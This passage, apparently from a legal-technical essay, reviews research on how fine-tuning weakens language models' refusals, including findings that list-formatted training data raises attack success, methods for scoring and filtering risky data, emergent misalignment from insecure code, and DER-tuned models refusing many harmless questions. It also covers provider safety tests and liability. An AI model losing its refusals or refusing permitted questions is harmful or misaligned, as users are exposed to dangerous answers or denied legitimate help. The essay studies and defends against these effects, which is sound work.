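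$$\eta\; g(z)\cdot g(z')$$

Here η is the step size, *g*(*z*) and *g*(*z′*) are the two gradients, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, built a score from this formula. They took ten requests for help with illegal activities and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They then averaged the gradients of the harmful pairs and of the refusals separately. A training example's score is its match with the harmful answers minus its match with the refusals:

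$$\text{score}(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because a model's opening words usually reveal whether it is refusing.

Real gradients have millions or billions of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let *g*_harm be (0.8, 0.6) and *g*_safe be (0.8, −0.6).

| Training example | Gradient | Match with harmful answers | Match with refusals | Score |
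|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner ideas in a list | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Summary of a burglary report | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Polite refusal of a refund | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The burglary summary matches the harmful answers and the refusals equally well because both concern crime. Subtracting removes what the two have in common. Without this step, the ranking of Dolly was backwards: the 100 examples closest to the harmful answers led to an attack success rate of 4.9%, and the 100 farthest from them led to 47.9%. With it, the highest-scoring examples led to a rate of 53.3% and the lowest-scoring to 17.5%.

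### The riskiest 100 examples

He et al. first used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and gave each tuned model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and only answers with the most harmful grade counted as successful attacks. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
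|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 closest to harmful examples in the model's internal state | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| The whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 13% to more than 70%, came from comparing internal states, although Reddy and colleagues attribute it to gradients. The gradient score was more consistent across datasets.

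Most of the selected examples were lists or mathematics. With reference answers about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. With reference answers about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions. To test whether the format itself mattered, the team rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This change raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%.

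Rewriting the answers hardly changed the information in them, so the test is good evidence that risk can come from an answer's form. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on numbered instructions for patients might therefore weaken the model's refusals more than a clinic that fine-tunes on the same advice written in ordinary sentences.

In at least one study, however, the choice of examples made little difference. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that training on the examples with the highest gradient scores, those with the lowest or a random selection weakened refusals to a comparable degree. Training on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7%. The researchers think refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which even a little ordinary training can disrupt. They had safety-trained at least some of the models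 themselves, so the refusals may have been weaker than those of a commercial model. If the result holds for commercial models too, a developer could not make fine-tuning safe just by filtering the training file.

A gradient computed before training also describes only the first step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that later steps can drift toward the weights that matter for safety even if the first ones avoid them. In its mathematical analysis, safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would multiply the loss by 16. He and colleagues say their score captures only some of training's effects, and they found that smaller batches tended to do more damage. Whether a file is safe could therefore depend on the customer's training settings.

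### Removing the risky examples

Two other methods, SEAL and DataShield, aim to keep a model safe by removing the riskiest examples and training on the rest.

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for every example in the customer's file. It looks for weights that make a model trained on the weighted file also give high probability to a separate set of safe answers. The full method trains two models together, one on the customer's data and the safe answers, the other on the customer's data alone. If the first model fits an example worse than the second, the example conflicts with the safe answers and loses weight. The developer then removes the examples with the lowest weights. Most of the experiments dropped the second model to save computation.

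Shen and colleagues ran their main tests on data that included 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, which is easier to filter than the clinics' file. They also tested SEAL on harmless data by removing the 10% it ranked lowest. GPT-4 compared the filtered model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on all the data, and rated the filtered model's better 52.6% of the time. Removing a random 10% did slightly better, at 53.5%.

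DataShield does not use gradients. Zhang and colleagues average the model's internal state over harmful answers and subtract the average over refusals, which gives a "compliance direction" *v*. They do this at the layer that best separates the two kinds of answer. If *h*(*y′*) is the average internal state over the answer the customer wants and *h*(*y*) is the average over the answer the base model would have given, the score is

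$$\bigl(h(y') - h(y)\bigr)\cdot v$$

A high score means the customer's answer is more compliant than the model's own answer would have been. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers estimate *h*(*y*) from the model's state at the end of the prompt.

They compared the methods by taking 10,000 examples from each dataset and removing the riskiest 20%. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 on one set of harmful requests.

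| Dataset | Before training | No filter | He and colleagues' score | SEAL | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 53.8% | 47.0% |

Every filter helped, but even the best left the model three to four times as likely to comply as before training. The comparison also lacks a model trained on data with examples removed at random. Some of its other figures look wrong. On Dolly, the Llama 3 results for He and colleagues' score match the unfiltered Qwen2.5 results to the last decimal on all three tests, which suggests a copying mistake.

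The same study compared these scores with a content filter, Llama Guard. Training Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most dangerous gave an attack success rate of 82.5%, slightly above the 79.3% for the gradient score and below DataShield's 91.0%. A random 1,000 gave 37.0%. The content filter was much worse at finding safe data. The 1,000 examples it rated least dangerous still gave 66.8%, while DataShield's safest 1,000 gave 2.0%, so a low content score gives a developer little assurance that data is safe to train on.

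DataShield's riskiest examples were mostly open-ended questions with long answers, and its safest were tasks such as classifying a text or finding a fact in it. The clinics' messages are probably more like the riskiest examples, because patients ask open questions and staff write replies in their own words.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the name DataShield for a different method, which averages risk scores from three models. They tested it on four other models, using Alpaca and Dolly. Removing the riskiest 20% of the data lowered the average attack success rate from 48.0% to 15.1%, compared with 42.4% after random removal. This is encouraging for developers that offer many models, because they could score a file once and reuse the scores. But they leave medical, legal and financial uses to later work, noting that unsafe behavior in those fields may differ from what general tests measure.

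### Scoring 939,343 examples

Gradients for large datasets used to take too much computation and storage. Reddy and colleagues greatly reduced both with a method they call SimpleLoRIF. It simplifies the method in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how individual training examples affect a model's predictions.

The compression has two stages. Multiplying a layer's gradient on both sides by fixed random matrices shrinks it from millions of numbers to a table of 32 by 32, or 1,024 numbers, while roughly preserving how similar it is to other gradients. The method then approximates that table by two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*, whose products fill in its entries. That leaves 64 numbers per layer. The similarity of two examples, *a* and *b*, is the sum over the layers ℓ of

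$$(u_\ell^{a}\cdot u_\ell^{b})\,(v_\ell^{a}\cdot v_\ell^{b})$$

SimpleLoRIF uses gradients from only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the stacked units that process the text in turn. Gradient calculations run backward from the output, so they can stop after those four blocks. SimpleLoRIF also omits LoRIF's correction for the curvature of the loss, because filtering requires only a ranking of the examples, not an exact estimate of each one's effect.

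The team used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to compute gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection for training models to follow instructions. This took 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe answers, grouped into clusters, and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

They then trained four models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives. The table shows attack success rates under the automated GCG attack, averaged over three training runs.

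| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 22%", is relative. For Qwen, attack success fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is 22% of the original 47.7%. It fell by 7.7 points for the small Llama model and 7 for Olmo. For the larger Llama model, it fell by 40% in relative terms but only 4.7 points, and random removal alone produced 2 of those.

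SafeTulu also did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, though the gains were smaller, at 3 to 6.7 points. Scores on mathematics, programming and medical questions stayed about the same or improved in most cases. But removing more data did not always help. When the team removed 40% of the data for the small Llama model, attack success rose to 39.0%, slightly higher than with no filter.

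These results show that a gradient score can improve a large training set, but Tulu 3 is a general collection that includes safety examples, not a business's private file. The researchers do not report attack success before training, so their figures measure the benefit of filtering, not the safety loss from training. All six authors are affiliated with DatologyAI, a data curation company that has an interest in showing that filtering is worthwhile. They have released SafeTulu, which lets others check the result.

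The filter also removed some data that a developer would want to keep. It discarded about 40% of the examples in two collections of safety data, including a plain refusal that the paper prints. This is probably because the score measures similarity to unsafe answers without subtracting similarity to refusals, so a refusal can rank high because of its subject. However, the team's version of He and colleagues' score includes the subtraction and did worse on all four models.

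The studies also disagree on what risky data looks like. Zhang and colleagues found that long answers were riskier. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks and records of failed attempts to run code may be a problem, though they stress that these patterns are only suggestive. So a developer could not yet reliably tell the clinics which messages to leave out.

### Telling insecure code from secure code

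Reddy and colleagues also tested gradients on emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that had become misaligned in this way. They measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched the gradients of those answers.

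The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Suppose three insecure examples score 9, 6 and 4, and three secure ones score 7, 3 and 2. The insecure example scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The measured AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model.

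Even an AUC of 0.865 leaves many errors. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the secure examples would catch about 47% of the insecure ones. With an AUC of 0.604, it would catch only about 10%.

More importantly, both figures come from models that had already trained on the insecure code. When the team computed the gradients with the original models, the AUC fell to 0.552 for Qwen and to 0.431 for Mistral, which is worse than guessing. The method could help a developer explain the misalignment afterwards, but not predict it before training. SafeTulu doesn't have this weakness, because the team scored and removed its data before training.

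Results for one model also did not reliably carry over to another. The Mistral model's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.832. But when the Qwen model's gradients were used with Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247, so the secure example scored higher than the insecure one about three times out of four. A developer that relied on that ranking would have removed mostly the wrong data.

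Gradients may not even be the best tool for diagnosis. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, traced a model's new tendency to answer some harmful requests back to particular training examples. It compared the model's internal states for its answers before and after training, then looked for training examples with a similar difference. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 examples and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge did. The computing cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method. But many of the top matches were openly harmful, so this search was easier than one through the clinics' messages.

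### When skipping a screen is careless

Cost is no longer a strong reason for developers not to use these methods. At Goodfire's assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, computing the gradients would cost about $20 for Tulu 3 and about 11 cents for 5,000 messages of similar length. The developer would also have to pay engineers, choose reference answers and deal with the flagged files. All of these methods process the customer's text, though no employee has to read it. They also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model lack.

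Under the Hand formula, even a screen that makes many mistakes is worth using if it costs less than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, an untested job carries an expected loss of $1,000, and a $200 test prevents 80% of it. Suppose the developer adds the hypothetical screen that catches 60% of risky files and flags 665 of every 10,000 uploads. Suppose also that the screen costs $1 per file and that only risky files lead to injuries.

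| Precaution | Average cost per job | Harm prevented per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Screen every file and test the flagged models | $14 | $480 |
| Test every model | $200 | $800 |

A developer that did nothing would be careless, since spending $14 on screening would have prevented $480 of harm. But screening would not be enough, because spending another $186 to test every model would prevent another $320 of harm. Screening would replace universal testing only if each test cost more than roughly $340 in this example. A developer whose tests cost less than that should test every model, whatever the screening result.

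The calculation also assumes that the screen works on the files in question. At a minimum, it should pick out risky files better than random selection, using only information available before training. The studies have shown something like this for examples within general datasets, but not for whole files from different customers or for medical advice. On this evidence, a court would have more reason to call the clinics' developer careless for not testing the tuned model than for not using a gradient score.

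That could change if researchers tested the scores on medical files. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a team building a medical assistant could remove only the data that most resembles answers endangering public health. A developer that knew the clinics' purpose could go further and use answers that name a dose as its reference for harm. The score might then flag staff replies that name doses, which a toxicity classifier would let through. Filtering by that score might also remove the replies the clinics most wanted the assistant to learn from.

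Even if skipping the screen was careless, the patient would have to show that using it would probably have prevented her injury. In the example, the screen and the follow-up test together prevent 48% of injuries, just short of an even chance. If the clinics had kept their messages, an expert could run the screen on the actual file. If the file scored below the threshold, the developer's failure to screen it made no difference to her.

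## What can a developer do without reading the data?

A developer that cannot read a customer's data can still change how the training works, test the tuned model, filter its answers and warn the customer. The reason it cannot read the data determines which of these steps it can take. In the clinic case, only a promise prevents the developer from reading the data, so it can take nearly all of them.

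### Three meanings of "cannot inspect"

Some developers choose not to read the data, and reading it would often be impractical anyway. In December 2025, Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples for tuning a Gemini model, which would take one reviewer about 14 working years at ten seconds per example. But a developer that doesn't read the data still has the file and can run any software on it.

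Other developers are not allowed to read the data because a contract, privacy law or a duty of professional secrecy forbids it. The clinics' messages are an example. A promise that no employee will read the messages doesn't rule out scanning them with software, but a promise to use the file only for training might. European data protection law also treats an automatic scan of medical records as processing them, even if nobody sees the result. But training processes every message too, so a contract that allows training can usually allow a safety scan if the two companies write it in.

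A developer may also be unable to access the data. On Amazon's Bedrock, the developer cannot access the accounts where its model trains. Microsoft hosts other companies' models on its own servers and does not share customers' content with those companies. If the clinics tuned an OpenAI model through Microsoft, only Microsoft could check the file. When customers fine-tune released weights themselves, the data never leaves their hands.

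| Step | Developer chooses not to read | Developer may not read | Data sits with another host | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the file with software | Yes | If the contract and the law allow it | Only the host or customer can | Only the customer can |
| Limit what training changes | Yes | Yes | Through the training software it supplies | It can only recommend this |
| Test the tuned model | Yes | Unless the contract forbids it | Only the host or customer can | Only the customer can |
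| Filter the answers | Yes | If the contract allows it | Only the host or customer can | Only the customer can |
| Warn the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the host | Yes, in the license or guide |

### Screening that reports only a score

A developer can scan training data with software and keep only the result. A 2025 version of Microsoft's guide describes software that checks training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the software finds such content above a set severity level, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Microsoft does not store the training data for these evaluations, only the final assessment of whether the tuned model can be deployed.

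When the developer cannot read the training file, the customer can screen it instead. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up alerts for sensitive information in their training files and for jailbreak prompts (requests worded to defeat a model's safeguards). This keeps the data private, but the developer has to trust the result, since a careless or dishonest customer could screen one file and train on another.

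A digital fingerprint would help the developer check that a customer's score belongs to the file submitted for training. Software computes the fingerprint, a short code, from the file, and the code changes if anyone alters a single letter. The customer sends the fingerprint with the score, and the developer's training software checks that the fingerprint matches the file it receives. This does not stop a customer from tampering with the screening program or repeatedly editing the file until it passes. It also does not help with gradient scores, which a customer cannot compute without the model's weights.

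Sealed hardware could solve most of these problems. The processor encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The clinics would check that this was the program they had agreed to, then send it their encrypted messages. The program would decrypt the messages, compute the score, and train and test the model, all inside the sealed memory. The developer would see the score and the test results but no messages, and the clinics would never see the weights. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from some chips of this kind. The program should report only one score for the whole file, since a score for every message would reveal more about the patients.

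None of this makes the score itself any better at finding risky files.

### Limiting what training can change

A developer can train in a way that protects refusals whatever the file contains, instead of looking for risky files. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It treated safety as the old task and the customer's work as the new one.

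The experiment imitated a hosted service. Each model first received safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. It was then fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on one of three harmless tasks: solving 5,000 school mathematics problems, classifying 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or completing 10,000 programming exercises. The attack success rate is an average over three public lists of harmful requests.

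The method they recommend is dark experience replay, or DER. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some safety examples together with *z*, the raw scores that the safe model gives to each possible next word. Fine-tuning then minimizes

$$L_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

*L*_customer is the usual measure of how badly the model fits the customer's data. The other term grows as the model's scores on the stored examples, *f*(*x*), move away from *z*, and λ sets that term's weight. Mixing in safety examples in the ordinary way trains the model to repeat the refusals. DER also preserves how highly the safe model scored each word. The stored set was 5% as large as the customer's data, which would be 250 examples for the clinics' 5,000 messages.

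The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Method | How it limits the training | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No limit | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER | Holds scores on stored safety examples steady | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a brief "unlearning" step before each update | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
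| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would harm stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps the model's internal state on the customer's data close to what it was | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the weights after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

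The customer loses a little performance. With DER, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and scored one to two points lower on the other tasks. Refresh Learning was slightly safer but lowered the film review score by eight points.

A developer that has not read the file cannot be sure it is harmless, so the team also ran the experiment with data containing 10% harmful examples. Attack success rates were 77% to 87% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% to 5.9% with DER, and they reached 16.6% with A-GEM. The reported rates for Learning without Forgetting are the same to the decimal as on harmless data in all three tasks, which looks like a copying mistake. When harmful examples made up 20% of the mathematics data, the rate for Learning without Forgetting rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

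DER's main drawback is that it makes the model too cautious. Alssum and colleagues asked the models tuned on partly harmful data to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models refused about 1% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, but with DER they refused 14.4% after the mathematics data and 16.1% after the programming data. Patients ask many harmless questions that sound alarming, so the clinics might well complain. Storing fewer safety examples might reduce the refusals, and cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised DER's attack success rate on the partly harmful mathematics data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. However, the team did not report how this cut affected refusals.

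The results probably overstate somewhat how well these methods work. The team did its own safety training on a fairly small dataset, so ordinary fine-tuning may have done more damage than it would to a commercial model. DER also worked on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, but all three models are small and old by now, and none of the tasks was medical.

For the clinics, much would depend on which safety examples the developer stored. Refusals to explain bomb-making might do little to preserve a refusal to name a dose. A developer that knew its customer ran clinics could write 250 refusals about medicines without reading any messages. But if the staff's replies often named doses, those refusals and the messages would train the model to do opposite things.

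A developer could also change the wording of the customer's answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a small Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one tuned on the original answers, and only slightly more harmful than it had been before training. Software could therefore have the base model rephrase the clinics' replies before training on them. The study didn't test rephrasing, which might not work as well because the rephrased replies would still contain information new to the model.

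All of these limits run inside the training software. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock supplies that software, so it could build in the limits before AWS copies the software into the closed accounts. The developer's lack of access to the data is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems.

### What the services check now

OpenAI checks both uploads and tuned models, but it is phasing out its fine-tuning platform. It closed the platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it stopped taking jobs from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can train models until January.

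OpenAI's screening of uploads seems to go beyond its public moderation tool. A user reports in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1-mini as unsafe, although the public tool had flagged nothing even at a threshold of 0.001. The same file had caused no problems with GPT-3.5. One customer's account is thin evidence, and it doesn't show whether the rejection was right. After training, OpenAI tells customers which of its 13 safety categories a blocked model failed, so they can add training data and try again.

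Microsoft still offers fine-tuning. The May 2026 version of its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists several OpenAI models that customers could tune, including GPT-4.1, and four models with released weights. Besides scanning the data, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. They can have a tuned model deployed automatically once training succeeds, but then they cannot run their own tests before it is deployed. Microsoft's tests cover the same four kinds of harm as its data scan, and an overconfident answer about a medicine doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

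AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* shows that Amazon also still offers fine-tuning, including for its own Nova 2 Lite. Bedrock has at least one automatic check on content. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* (August 2026) lists an error that appears when automated tests find material that may conflict with Anthropic's license terms. The other listed errors concern matters such as permissions, file formats and length. For Nova models, AWS's *Responsible use* calls safety a shared responsibility and tells customers to judge whether the outputs suit their purpose. Customers must also arrange testing and human oversight if those outputs feed into important decisions.

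Google leaves even more to the customer. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* makes evaluation of the tuned model optional and lets the customer choose what to measure. The sample code measures fluency. The guide's steps include no safety check of the file or the model, though Google may run checks that it does not describe there. Evaluation was still optional in July 2026, by which time Google Cloud had renamed the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

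According to this documentation, OpenAI and Microsoft would run a mandatory safety test on the clinics' assistant, but the clinics should not count on Amazon or Google to do so. The patient could use that difference in court. If two of the largest services test every tuned model before release, a developer that runs the training without any testing will struggle to argue that it was unreasonable to expect tests. A developer that did test could cite the same practice in its defense, even if its test had no questions about doses.

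### Filters and warnings

An output filter can work even if nobody knows that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that blocks harmful output without directly changing the model's behavior.

General filters are unlikely to catch an ordinary sentence about tablets, so someone would have to build a filter for doses. The clinics could build it, or the developer could if it had asked the clinics about their plans. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and can block individual users, but those measures target people who abuse a model, and this patient asked an innocent question. Any filter also has to process patients' conversations, so a contract that covers only the training file would need another clause to cover them.

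A developer can warn customers that fine-tuning may make a model less safe without access to their data or the tuned model. The warning may be new to them, since Fraser and colleagues believe that most well-meaning companies that fine-tune models are unaware of the loss of safety. A developer that has tested the tuned model can add the results, for example that the base model gave harmful answers to 2 of 1,000 questions about medicines and the clinics' model to 9.

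### Testing for prevention and for proof

Testing the tuned model can prevent an injury, because the developer can withhold a dangerous model or repeat its safety training. If an injury does occur, the saved results can help show whether fine-tuning caused it.

To decide whether to release a fine-tuned model, the developer needs to know how often it gives harmful answers. To show what fine-tuning changed, the developer also needs the base model's answers to the same questions. If a service allowed up to 2% harmful answers, a model whose rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% after fine-tuning would pass, even though it gave harmful answers more than four times as often as the base model.

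Proof also depends on which records the developer keeps. Microsoft's practice of keeping only the test's verdict protects its customers' privacy but would leave the patient with little evidence. The test questions are the developer's own, so storing them reveals nothing about the clinics' messages, but the answers might occasionally repeat something from the training data. A developer could therefore encrypt the results and leave the key with the clinics, who would have to produce it under a court order.

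### How much test results vary

A single test result can mislead, because chance affects both a model's training and its answers. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They then gave every model 440 harmful requests.

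Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect depended on chance. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Results also varied when the team tested the same model five times, generally more for tuned models than for base models.

Variation between training runs is another reason for the developer to keep the tuned model itself, not just the data and settings used to make it. Microsoft lets customers set the seed, and says that repeating a job with the same seed and settings should give the same result but might not in rare cases. If a court had only a retrained copy, it could be judging a different model from the one the patient used.

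Pass marks are also less effective because a customer can retrain a model until it passes by chance. If a model is so close to the threshold that each new training run has an even chance of passing, a customer who tries four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass. Changes to the test can also affect whether a model passes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset once produced a model that passed the safety test, but later produced one that failed, with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem.

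Small tests are especially unreliable. In the experiments on six datasets by Pandey and colleagues, one attack succeeded on 11 of 80 harmful requests before fine-tuning on legal data and on 15 of 80 afterwards. The rate rose from 13.75% to 18.75%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1375 \times 0.8625}{80} + \frac{0.1875 \times 0.8125}{80}} \approx 0.058$$

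or 5.8 points. The rise is less than one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. With the same rates, that would take about 430 requests to each model.

Because both models answer the same requests, a tester can learn a little more by counting only the answers that changed. The evidence of harm is strongest if the tuned model fails on the same 11 requests as the original plus four new ones. If fine-tuning had no effect, each changed answer would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and all four would get worse about one time in 16. That result suggests a loss of safety but would still be weak evidence in a lawsuit. It also doesn't show that the tuned model is safe, since a test this small could easily miss a real loss.

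### Proving that fine-tuning caused an answer

Larger tests can support a stronger claim. If the base model gives a harmful answer in 2 of every 1,000 conversations and the tuned model in 9, fine-tuning accounts for seven of the nine. In general, the share of later harmful answers due to fine-tuning is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{0.009 - 0.002}{0.009} \approx 78\%$$

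If fine-tuning more than doubles the rate of harmful answers, it accounts for more than half of them. A court with no better evidence about a particular harmful answer could then find that fine-tuning more likely than not caused it.

The 78% is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If they come from a single test of 1,000 questions per model, they are based on eleven harmful answers in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about zero to 98%. With 10,000 questions per model and the same rates, the interval narrows to roughly 64% to 86%. Software can easily ask 10,000 questions, but somebody has to write them, and another model would have to grade most of the answers.

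A safety score averaged over all kinds of questions may also be a poor measure of how a model answers questions about doses. If the clinics kept the conversation, an expert could put the patient's exact question to both the base model and the tuned model several hundred times, with the same instructions and settings. Suppose the base model refuses all 300 times and the tuned model names a dose 180 times. The base model's true rate could still be as high as about 1%, but even then fine-tuning would account for around 98% of the tuned model's dangerous answers. This test provides far better evidence than a general safety score, and nobody has to open the training file to run it.

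### When the base model's refusals were fragile

Hacker and Holweg would use this kind of comparison to decide who is liable. Under their proposed rule, the customer alone is liable if the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. If it does, the original developer is liable. If both the model and the modification contributed, the developer and the customer may be jointly and severally liable.

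If the base model always refused the patient's question, the clinics alone would be liable. The rule is harder to apply if the base model gives a harmful answer 2 times in 1,000 and the fine-tuned model 9 times. A court could treat the base model's rate as negligible, or it could find that the clinics made an existing risk worse and hold both companies liable. The term "statistically significant" does not settle this without an agreed rate to compare with. It also favors a developer that tests very little, because a model that gives a harmful answer 2 times in 1,000 has an 85% chance of giving none in a test of 80 questions.

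The rule has a more basic weakness when the model's refusals were already fragile before fine-tuning. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows that something changed during training, but not whether more robust refusals would have withstood the same data. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems produced an attack success rate of 66.0%, while DER produced 0.5% with the same problems. If the model had been safe before training, Hacker and Holweg's rule would hold the customer who supplied the problems entirely responsible for the 66.0%, even though the developer could have avoided nearly all of it by using DER.

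Hacker and Holweg leave some room for holding the developer liable. In several of their examples, they conclude that the original developer is not liable, but they assume that it instructed its users adequately and no longer controls the modified model. A host that runs the training and serves the tuned model still controls it. Hacker and Holweg also argue that each company must do what is possible, reasonable and appropriate to prevent harm, given how much control it has. By that standard, the clinics' developer could be liable for leaving out a limit on training that was easy to apply, even though the base model passed every test.

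A fairer comparison would change one company's contribution at a time. An expert could retrain the base model on the clinics' messages, both in the ordinary way and with DER, using several seeds for each. If the assistant named doses only after the ordinary runs, the developer's choice of method was a cause of the injury, along with the messages. The expert could also train the base model on harmless files from other businesses. If most of those files removed the same refusal, the clinics' messages would not be unusual, and the better explanation would be that the base model could not withstand ordinary fine-tuning. The developer could run this second experiment on public datasets before selling the service to anyone.

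## Who is liable under European law?

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, the developer and the clinics would probably both be liable to the patient. Liability depends largely on who controls a product, and a developer that runs the fine-tuning has control whether or not it reads the data. No court has tested this interpretation yet, because the rules cover only products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

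The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and many started late. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished less than four months before the deadline. Twelve other states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally use the Directive itself against a private company, but her court must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

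The start date will also cause disputes, because the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Suppose the developer launched its base model in mid-2026 and the clinics fine-tuned it in 2027. According to the Directive's preamble, a substantially modified product is essentially a new one. The patient would therefore argue that fine-tuning changed the model substantially and brought it under the new rules. The developer would answer that the fine-tuned model was still the 2026 model, and that the old rules never made clear whether software was a product.

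### Whether the assistant is a defective product

The new rules make clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or on a remote server, and that companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. But information is not a product, and the developer could argue that the patient's injury came from information, in this case a sentence about a dose. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product.

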